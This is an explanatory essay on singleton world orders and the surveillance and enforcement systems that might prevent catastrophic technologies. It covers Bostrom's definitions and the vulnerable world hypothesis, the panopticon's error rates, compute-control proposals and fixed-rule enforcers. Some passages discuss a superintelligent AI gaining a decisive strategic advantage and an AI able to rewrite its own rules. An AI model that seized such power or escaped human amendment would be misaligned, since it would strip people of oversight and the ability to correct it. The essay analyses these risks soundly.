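# Singleton designs: how a single system that monitors and forbids dangerous activity could work, and what could make it legitimate

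## What a singleton is and how its designs can differ

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which no rival can displace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this use of the word in the late 1990s, borrowing it from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The term covers many possible futures, from a democratic world federation to rule by a single machine.

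Much of the interest in singletons comes from the protection they might offer. If a handful of people could one day build a weapon able to destroy or cripple civilization, a world of separate states would be vulnerable wherever one state policed badly or refused to police at all. Bostrom later proposed a strong version of this worry, the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that some attainable level of technology makes such devastation almost certain unless the world is far better policed and governed than it is now. A singleton could remove that weakness, but it would need an enforcer, a part that detects dangerous activity and stops it. People who have proposed such systems disagree about what the enforcer should be. Some want a mechanism that applies a short list of bans, while others want a superintelligent machine that uses its own judgement, or even a merged collective mind. They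 disagree just as much about what could give any enforcer the right to rule.

### The definition and its history

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens lived close enough to challenge it.

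In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain its behaviour. Two months later, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He explained that a singleton needed no unity of mind and could contain any number of independent human minds. It had more to do with efficiency on a global scale, which would rule out a wasteful race to colonize space of the kind the economist Robin Hanson had modelled. He left open what the efficiency was for, and said the goal could simply be to let everyone pursue their own aims without coercion.

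The word next appears in the appendix to Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom worries there about evolution among minds that run on computers and copy themselves almost instantly. Competition may favour minds that spend nothing on what he calls hobbies, activities that humans value but that earn no return. A society could tax the pure producers to support the hobbyists, but a neighbouring society without the tax would then outcompete it. The policy works only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

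The 2005 paper, which Bostrom describes as a write-up of those informal remarks, applies the same reasoning to other problems: arms races, a colonization race that uses up the resources of space, and one state or clique gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everybody else. According to Bostrom, all possible singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems like these.

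*Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machine intelligence, keeps that core and uses it in an argument about who could take over the future. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. It adds that a patient singleton that took care to avoid catastrophe could take over much of the accessible universe with no more intelligence than humans already have. On that view, humanity mainly lacks coordination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term is looser and counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. That is too loose for a protective system, because a humanity that is coherent on the whole may still contain a laboratory that nobody can stop, and one such laboratory may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

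### Why the concept is wider than world government

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, so the term does not imply approval. A friendly superintelligent machine would also qualify if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would what he calls a transcending upload, a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it became superintelligent and dominated the world.

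His remaining examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would form an "agency" in his broad sense. Bostrom (1997) had already asked in *Predictions from Philosophy?* whether such convergence is likely. Better technology lets agents change the world to fit their desires, and eventually change their desires to fit their higher-order desires. If influential agents have only a few highest-order desires, civilization may therefore have only a few possible end states. He illustrates a case with two end states by imagining two religions, either of which would come to dominate any civilization where it arose. Either outcome would presumably be a singleton in the later sense. This kind of singleton requires agreement only within one civilization, and another civilization could settle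 on something quite different.

A moral code could also create a singleton. The code would require its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people had accepted it, and could monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might spread to everyone. If it were detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even though it would have no capital or head of state.

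He concludes that world government is one type of singleton among many. The two concepts actually overlap, since the world government in his space colonies example is not a singleton. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. In 1998 he allowed that it might even choose to house a ruthlessly competitive ecology within its borders.

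McCluskey (1998) doubted that this was a new idea and proposed a plainer name for what Bostrom had described on the mailing list, "noncoercive world government". He added that the phrase probably sounded odd because it was difficult to satisfy all of Bostrom's wishes at once. This criticism is only partly fair to the general concept, because shared values or a shared code can coordinate a world without a government. It is harder to answer for singletons that exist to forbid things, because a system that stops people from building what they want coerces them, however pleasant it is for everyone else.

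### How little a singleton can do

Bostrom's 2005 paper describes a limiting case in which a superintelligent machine might run things so that people hardly noticed it from day to day. It would maintain background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else alone. In *Superintelligence* he adds that a singleton could place very strict limits on its own power, for instance by only making sure that everyone respects certain international rules.

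Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) applies this idea to the settlement of space. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" enforces contracts, protects property, defends the country and does nothing more. Under the proposal, every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI. This AI would keep a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the new colony, and would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves as they pleased. Although the code is minimal, the AI might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system to enforce it.

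It is not obvious whether a government this limited counts as a singleton. An enforcer on Earth might block the making of a few kinds of weapon but not control taxes or borders, the two things Bostrom mentions when he describes control over major features of a domain. If the enforcer could tax but chooses not to, it still qualifies, because the definition concerns abilities and the restraint is a self-imposed standard of the sort he allowed for in 1998. The answer is less clear if its builders left out every capacity beyond the few bans. It would still determine what anyone on the planet may build, which is arguably a major feature of the domain. But it could do nothing about overfishing or a trade war, and Bostrom takes the ability to solve global coordination problems to be common to all singletons.

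For protective purposes, it makes sense to call an enforcement system a singleton if no government, company or army can switch it off, evade it or overrule it. Such a system is the world's one highest authority on the matters it covers, even if it bans very few activities. An inspectorate with a long list of bans is not a singleton if a great power could expel it.

The test also shows which part of a design is the singleton. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for example through a vote to add a prohibition, after which the nightwatchmen in every star system would change their policy. In that version the machines only enforce the code, and the highest agency is the voters together with the machines that carry out their decisions. If nobody could amend the code, the highest agency would be the machines and the rules inside them.

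### Threats that no agency can prevent

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent "any" threat to itself, and the blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) takes the word literally. It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat does this to every possible agency. If even one such threat exists, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, so none can have the power that Bostrom ascribes to singletons.

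There are several plausible candidates. The heat death of the universe would leave it at maximum entropy, where no information processing can take place. The universe might instead tear itself apart or collapse, or some resource that every agency needs might run out sooner. Space might also be in a metastable state, so that a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form naturally and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it met. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach us at any moment.

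The objection is right about the wording but does little damage to the concept, and the blog post already contains most of the fix. The post notes that a universal, inevitable threat cannot be the work of an agency, because that agency could have chosen to act otherwise. If "threats" means only challenges from other agents, heat death no longer counts as one.

The definition also needs a limit on distance. Bostrom's 2002 paper mentions that an alien civilization might set off a vacuum collapse through its physics experiments, which would be the act of an agent but one that nobody on Earth could prevent. A singleton is therefore a world order whose highest agency can defeat any challenge from agents within its reach, inside its domain or outside. The 1998 wording comes close, since it allows for constraints of physical nature such as heat death, but it mentions only external competition, and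 a system that polices a planet faces at least as much danger from its own subjects. The amended definition still requires the power to control major features of the domain, and protective designs need nothing stronger.

### Whether a singleton will form

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 1998 Bostrom stated a bolder "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the not-too-distant future. In 2002 he called it an open question whether one would form. By 2005 he still considered the question open but thought the hypothesis more likely true than not.

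One of his reasons is historical. Human organization has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies, and one step further would produce a singleton. This trend is only suggestive evidence, because each earlier unit grew in competition with its neighbours, and a step that leaves no neighbours may not follow from the earlier ones.

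Technology is a better reason to expect a singleton. Improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, better communications and artificial intelligence would all make central control easier. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might also give one group so large a lead that it could stop all others from catching up. But such a lead does not automatically produce a singleton. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years in the 1940s and did not use them to take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that draws heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book, attributes this to "quintessentially human considerations" and suggests that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers.

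Finally, people might come to want a singleton, especially after a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, both grew out of world wars. But neither body ever gained the power to overrule its strongest members, so they are also evidence that a catastrophe may not be enough to produce a singleton.

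The hypothesis could fail for several reasons. Bostrom himself notes that cryptography could frustrate any singleton that relies on strong central control, and that enlightened resistance may keep a singleton from forming if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits. Distance is another obstacle. Forethought notes that news of a conquest in one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next, which rules out observing and punishing from a centre. If independent colonies spread before a singleton exists on Earth, it may be too late to form one. The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because it claims only that a singleton will form "eventually", and the absence of one in any given century doesn't contradict that.

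### Rigidity and legitimacy

The most important differences between protective singletons are in their rigidity and legitimacy. Rigidity is how little the enforcer's behaviour can vary, and legitimacy is the right to rule. Bostrom mentions rigidity in passing as one of the vices of large human bureaucracies, and warns against assuming that every singleton would have them.

A system's rigidity depends on its discretion and its entrenchment, which are easy to confuse. Discretion is how far the enforcer may judge a case on its merits instead of matching it to a fixed list. Entrenchment is how hard it is to change the enforcer's rules. A system is most rigid when it has little discretion and deeply entrenched rules, but it can have either without the other.

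| | Rules hard to change | Rules easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| Little discretion | A sealed machine disables any device that matches a list of designs, and its builders left no way to edit the list | A similar machine takes its list from a world assembly, which can revise it at any session |
| Wide discretion | A superintelligence with a permanent goal of protecting civilization weighs each project for itself | The security agency of a world republic weighs each case, and parliament can rewrite its mandate next year |

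An enforcer's discretion and the entrenchment of its code should be distinguished because they fail differently. Forethought warns that if the nightwatchmen's code is too minimal, or too easy to update, rogue actors will find a way around its letter or get the code itself changed. Getting around the letter of a rule is the standard weakness of an enforcer with little discretion, and making the rule harder to amend doesn't fix it. Rogue actors can get the code changed when entrenchment is low. The opposite error is a code so broad and so hard to update that it closes off moral and social progress.

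People disagree about how entrenched a singleton could become. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton perpetually stable. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a given set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Entrenchment also depends on who is trying to make the change, since an AI whose rules no human could amend might still be able to rewrite them itself.

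Legitimacy is different from power. A group that wins a decisive lead in AI may be able to forbid whatever it likes, but that doesn't give it the right to do so. An elected world council without police or weapons would have the right to forbid dangerous activity but no way to enforce a ban.

Acceptance means that people believe a power is rightful or comply with it willingly. It is the more misleading of the two because it looks like evidence of a right to rule. Walker observes that the public seems relatively comfortable with digital monopolies and wonders whether it would even object morally to an all-powerful AI. If he is right, such a system might meet little resistance, but that would not show that it was entitled to rule. A singleton that used mind control could have the sincere approval of every person alive, but their approval would do nothing to justify its rule.

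An enforcer can also be justified but lack public support, since a population may resent one that it set up by a fair procedure and has every reason to keep. Bostrom treated justification and support separately in 2002, when he argued for being ready to use force, as a last resort, against a country that insists on developing a world-ending technology. He thought the stakes justified intervention, and that public support mattered because democracies find it hard to act decisively without it. Even if he is right about intervention, a right to act once in an emergency is much narrower than a right to govern everyone afterwards.

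## What the system would watch for and how it would intervene

A protective singleton needs a list of activities to forbid, or at least a way to decide what to forbid. The usual starting point is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial technologies, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, and he points out that a technology can't be un-invented.

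Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb requires only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep the discovery quiet, but other physicists would soon have made it too. A ban on nuclear physics would have left expelled students and professors guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance.

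Under the hypothesis, civilization will be devastated if technological development continues and the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states believe their vital security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

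Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Relative to population, a 15% death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify outcomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic controls. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

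### Which dangers call for which powers

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why. In the "easy nukes" case, individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction. The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

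"Safe first strike" involves governments with fairly ordinary motives. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines, so neither could attack without facing retaliation. A technology that made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect would have removed that protection, and mutual fear could have led either side to strike first. In "worse global warming", no single actor can do much damage, but billions of people have a reason to do a little, and the total is devastating.

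The last type is an accident. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom imagines scientists making a similar mistake about a physics experiment, which then turns the Earth into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that would convert whatever it touched. Even a perfectly coordinated world might run such an experiment, because everybody involved would believe that the benefits outweighed the risks.

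| Vulnerability | Who causes the harm | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | A few people with extreme motives | Close policing of individuals, and authority over any state that refuses to police them |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | Powerful states with ordinary motives | Authority over states |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | A great many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary gain | Authority over states, which can then regulate in the usual way |
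| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | Responsible people who misjudge a hidden risk | Caution and better risk assessment |

Close surveillance matters most for weapons that are easy to make. Pollution, by contrast, builds up slowly, so a government can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Some problems other than weapons might still require much stronger social control, such as an invention that made organized crime far easier to expand. Better domestic policing could even make conflicts between states worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have relied on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world of efficient police states could therefore be more exposed to a first strike than the present one.

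He considers four responses: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects limited help from restricting technology. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and slowing dangerous lines of work mostly just delays the danger. A more promising version is differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. This doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

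Changing motives would do even less against easy weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, so the number of willing attackers needed to devastate civilization could be one or many thousands. He treats this number as roughly equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only about 0.3 of a tenfold step, which is 10% of the range if it covers three steps and 5% if it covers six.

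That leaves policing and global governance. Weapons that are easy to make may require both, since one state that refuses to police can endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy. The argument supports the power to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that could end in devastation. It does not support forcing states to cooperate on anything else.

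### When the danger is competition itself

A ban on weapons targets acts that almost everybody already condemns, but *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a danger from space colonization in which each participant does something quite innocent. Hanson imagines "seeds" that travel to oases such as stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one belongs to whoever arrives first. If colonists differ enough in their values and the race lasts long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those who do whatever it takes to stay there.

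Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and one in every *A* survives the journey on average. The population then grows by a factor of *G* = *N*/*A* in each generation. If a generation covers distance *x* in time *T*, colonists at the leading edge must maximize their speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *G* at 1 or more. Whenever *G* is above 1, some colonists could give up some growth to launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, and so pull ahead. This continues until *G* falls to 1, meaning that an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. Hanson likens the process to a wildfire that burns through a "cosmic commons" and leaves mostly charcoal and ash.

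In Bostrom's terms, this is closest to "worse global warming", since the damage comes from ordinary incentives spread over many actors. But an enforcer could not wait for the damage to accumulate before regulating. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explains that while the economy around Earth is still growing fast, richer and more advanced expeditions can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, the speed of light keeps pursuers from catching whoever is ahead, so threats from the centre stop working. So the enforcer must either be in control before a varied group of colonists gets away or travel with them, as Forethought's nightwatchmen would.

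Hanson's example of successful control requires a strong, stable central government to ensure for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality. Each colonist must also work to prevent deviation in neighbours, descendants and their own future selves. A singleton might do better to settle the ownership of stars in advance, which would remove the reward for arriving first. However, Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, and his 1998 paper leaves coordination among colonies to later research. He has modest confidence in the scenario. In 2008 he gave a probability of 5% or more that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants.

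### The high-tech panopticon

On Earth, an enforcer would have to sense what people are doing, classify some of it as dangerous, intervene in time, and protect itself from anyone who wanted to disable or capture it. The best-known picture of how this could work is Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon". The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

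In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" decides what to do. Citizens may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

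He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of the entire world population would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't derive the $140 from the price of any existing device, or divide it between equipment, computing and staff. Monitoring 8 billion people at that price would cost $1.12 trillion a year, which is less than 1% of world output only if output exceeds $112 trillion. When the paper appeared, output was that high only on measures that adjust for differences in local prices.

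Bostrom expects the system to save money overall at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This assumes that the system works as intended and that its software is accurate enough to keep alarms from overwhelming the officers.

### How accurate the classifier would have to be

If one person in a million, out of 8 billion, were willing and able to cause a catastrophe each year, there would be 8,000 attempts a year. If each attempt had the same chance *m* of getting past the enforcer, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of them would be (1 − *m*)^8,000. To keep the yearly risk of catastrophe under 1%, this figure must be above 0.99, which allows about 1.3 misses per million attempts. Even a 1% yearly risk adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.

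The independence assumption has little effect on the limit. No matter how the attempts are related, the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed 8,000 times the average miss rate, so an average of 1.25 misses per million attempts would always be low enough. The assumption matters much more when checking whether a real system meets the limit, because a rare fault that affects every sensor at once may never show up in ordinary testing. If attempts were spread evenly over the year and every attempt during a complete outage succeeded, about 40 seconds of outage would use up the year's allowance.

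False alarms are a separate problem. A rate of 0.1% per person per year would flag 8 million innocent people a year, about 1,000 for each real case. But a tag that classifies behaviour all day has many chances to make a mistake each year. If the rate were 0.1% per person per day, the system would flag 8 million innocent people daily.

Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. A short call to ask for a better view of someone's workbench is a nuisance, and a thousand such calls might be justified if they prevented a catastrophe. Prison is more serious, but Bostrom suggests that after easy nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In the example, that ratio would put 800,000 innocent people in prison each year, and achieving it would require cutting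 the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%.

A second check could clear most of the innocent people who are flagged. Bostrom mentions a version in which a hundred random citizens watch an anonymous clip, which goes to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. With 8 million alarms a year, this would require 800 million viewings a year. The harder requirement is that the reviewers almost never dismiss a real case, since each one they dismiss counts towards the same allowance of 1.3 per million.

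The example depends heavily on the number of attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, but someone willing to cause a catastrophe may not be able to. If there were only eight attempts a year, the enforcer could miss about 1.3 per thousand and still keep the risk acceptable, which is a much more realistic standard. The same 0.1% false-alarm rate would then flag a million innocent people for each real case, so watching everyone would be harder to justify.

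### Watching materials instead of people

An enforcer can avoid much of this trouble if the dangerous activity needs something scarce. If an inspectorate watched 10,000 facilities, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, it would investigate about ten innocent ones a year, and it wouldn't need to know what people do at home.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious model. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that governments could not keep the general nuclear secrets but could still restrict raw materials, processes and key components. Bostrom puts the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, and no group outside a government is believed ever to have had such a weapon. Sandberg adds that non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions, so control of materials does not fully explain this success.

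Bostrom proposes something similar for biology. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need to buy their own synthesis machines. This approach fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass, metal and batteries are in his thought experiment, which leaves surveillance of people as the only option.

Sandberg raises the wider question of whether bans on technology can last at all. He discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", the idea that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Not every conceivable machine can be built, because resources are finite and the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Sandberg thinks the relevant question is whether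 an advanced civilization could achieve any significant capability that someone in it wanted. If it could, banning a dangerous technology would only delay it.

The record of past bans is mixed. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption but failed because code was too easy to move. Decades of global efforts have not stopped recreational drugs, but they have drastically reduced scientific research on these drugs. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on the battlefield, and interest in them appears low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg attributes the success of these bans to very low demand.

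None of the bans he surveyed was completely effective, but he concludes from cases like these that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decisions. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a say.

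A singleton would provide a single point of decision and enforcement, but it would not make a technology bulkier and might not make people want it less. This is a serious limitation, because present-day states find lightweight, desirable technologies the hardest to control. A singleton's greatest advantage over present-day states may be with technologies like nuclear weapons, where the materials are already scarce and the main obstacle to control is that states disagree.

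Advanced AI is an intermediate case. Training the largest models requires many specialized chips, which come from a few very expensive factories and use a lot of electricity. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would rely on these physical requirements. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation used in AI training, and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The draft would also prohibit some kinds of research.

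The proposal does well on Sandberg's test of visible infrastructure but badly on demand, since governments and companies have strong reasons to want powerful AI. Chips also have many harmless uses, whereas Sandberg notes that plants for refining nuclear material are unsuitable for other purposes. An inspector must therefore learn something about what the chips are used for, as well as count them. The drafters accept that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. If a dangerous system eventually needed only a few chips, the enforcer would have to watch far more places and might again have to watch people.

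### Intervening in time and guarding the enforcer

Ordinary law enforcement can rely partly on deterrence, but the people this system most needs to stop would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught, so the enforcer must act while they are still preparing. Bostrom says that whether this is feasible depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that should remain legal. A plot that takes a year and requires unusual equipment leaves time for questions and an inspection. If a plot takes only an afternoon and household goods, the enforcer may have to act on much weaker evidence or hand the decision to automated defences.

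The panopticon's officers can talk to the wearer, send an inspector, a drone or a police unit, and arrest the few who refuse repeated warnings to stop. Bostrom also mentions a gentler measure for people who are only weakly suspected, denying them access to the necessary materials. He suggests that a global authority could order states to dismantle all nuclear weapons and make its inspections as intrusive as necessary. It could also keep its own arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried to break out of the agreement.

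An authority with that arsenal, or with a camera on every person, would be an attractive target, and some of the danger would come from its own staff. If one person in a million has extreme motives and vetting does no better than chance, an agency with 5 million employees would employ about five such people. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system could operate only with the permission of several independent parties and each official would receive only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks machine learning and cryptography might make such a system effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice. Decentralized monitoring is another possible safeguard.

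A surveillance system of this kind would take years to build, but a new danger might come with only hours or days of warning. One compromise is to build the capability early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this creates a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone could turn on for the wrong reasons. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might still lower the risk of tyranny if it took the place of a rushed one during a crisis.

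### Objections to the hypothesis

Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy mass destruction. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme but very unlikely scenarios may be a poor guide to policy.

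The demand for data is a fair reply to people who say the danger is already growing, though Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom's paper does not claim this. It is a weaker reply to worries about a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had technical training and headed the American military staff, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire, but once they had learned enough chemistry, they would realize that a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sands, and that the blaze could spread across the surface.

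These examples make a hidden vulnerability easier to believe in, but they are little help in estimating how probable one is. If, as the reply to Hanson holds, a harmless trend is no evidence against the hypothesis, it is hard to see what would be, short of developing every possible technology. Meanwhile, universal surveillance would be certain to impose burdens.

Nielsen also takes seriously the opposite possibility, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It says roughly that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even without stronger policing or global government. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, and observes that where people stand on it shapes how they think the world should be governed. He also argues that the laws of physics don't fix how vulnerable the world is. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic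 depends partly on people's immune systems. This favours protective technology over surveillance, because a vulnerable world could become less so without anyone watching its citizens.

The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* challenges two of the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear technological development must continue. The first point weakens the case for monitoring everyone more than it weakens the hypothesis. A single attacker is enough for the most destructive weapons, but as the eight-attempt example shows, when attackers are very rare, there are far more false alarms for each real attack. Bostrom explicitly makes continued development a condition of the hypothesis, so the dispute is about whether people could stop the dangerous branches without stopping everything else. Sandberg's survey suggests that they sometimes could,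 for a while.

Other critics have treated the panopticon as Bostrom's recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* called his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", though its author conceded that the wording was sloppy after a commenter objected. Bostrom argues only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance and global governance, which other considerations may outweigh. A comment on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion of the working paper, also took the panopticon to be an extreme hypothetical, and advised Bostrom to reconsider the passage before publication.

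Bostrom kept it, and says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It should also depend on how well the system would work, since a panopticon that missed one attack in a thousand would be nearly as burdensome as a perfect one and might prevent very little. Bostrom suggests that anyone trying to protect civilization in practice may be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and improving the detection of disease outbreaks. He warns that these would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

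## Enforcement by fixed rules

The most rigid enforcer would work from a fixed list of triggers, each with a predetermined response, without judging individual cases. A fire sprinkler, for example, opens when the air around it reaches a certain temperature, whether the heat comes from a burning curtain or a badly placed heater.

Mathematically, the enforcer is a function *f* from possible observations to possible actions, and *f* never changes after the builders switch the system on. The builders choose triggers, each a set of observations, and pair every trigger with one action. If an observation belongs to a trigger, the enforcer carries out the matching action, and otherwise it does nothing. An observation can include past readings, so a trigger can cover a pattern that builds up over months, such as repeated purchases of one chemical.

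Anyone who has a copy of the function *f* and knows what the sensors will register can work out what the enforcer will do. A suspicious government could therefore run its copy on simulated readings before agreeing to the system. This only helps if the triggers are simple enough to check. A neural network with frozen weights is also a fixed function, but nobody could test it on every possible video image.

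An argument or a bribe can affect the enforcer only by changing what its sensors register. The enforcer also has no goal that more computers or territory would serve, so it will not seek more power unless its builders include that in its list of responses. These guarantees don't extend to the people around the machine, and a technician might still take a bribe to disconnect a camera.

### Active shields

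Drexler made an early proposal of roughly this kind in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about molecular nanotechnology. He expected engineers to build "assemblers", tiny machines that could make almost anything, including more of themselves, out of common materials. He warned that some self-copying machines might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He thought neither treaties nor conquest could suppress the research for ever, so he proposed a permanent defence, which he called an active shield to distinguish it from a fixed wall. It would consist of nanomachines that fought dangerous self-copying machines much as white blood cells fight bacteria.

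Drexler's clearest example of an active shield is a defence against nuclear missiles. A system in space would detect the launch of a thousand missiles, classify it as an attempted first strike, and try to destroy them. If it fired only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space. Its builders could also make it unable to tell the two sides apart. No general would give it daily orders, and other nations could inspect the key designs, components and production steps. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives each side some protection and threatens neither. The comparison works only because the shield is so rigid. A rival would have good reason to fear one that somebody could redirect.

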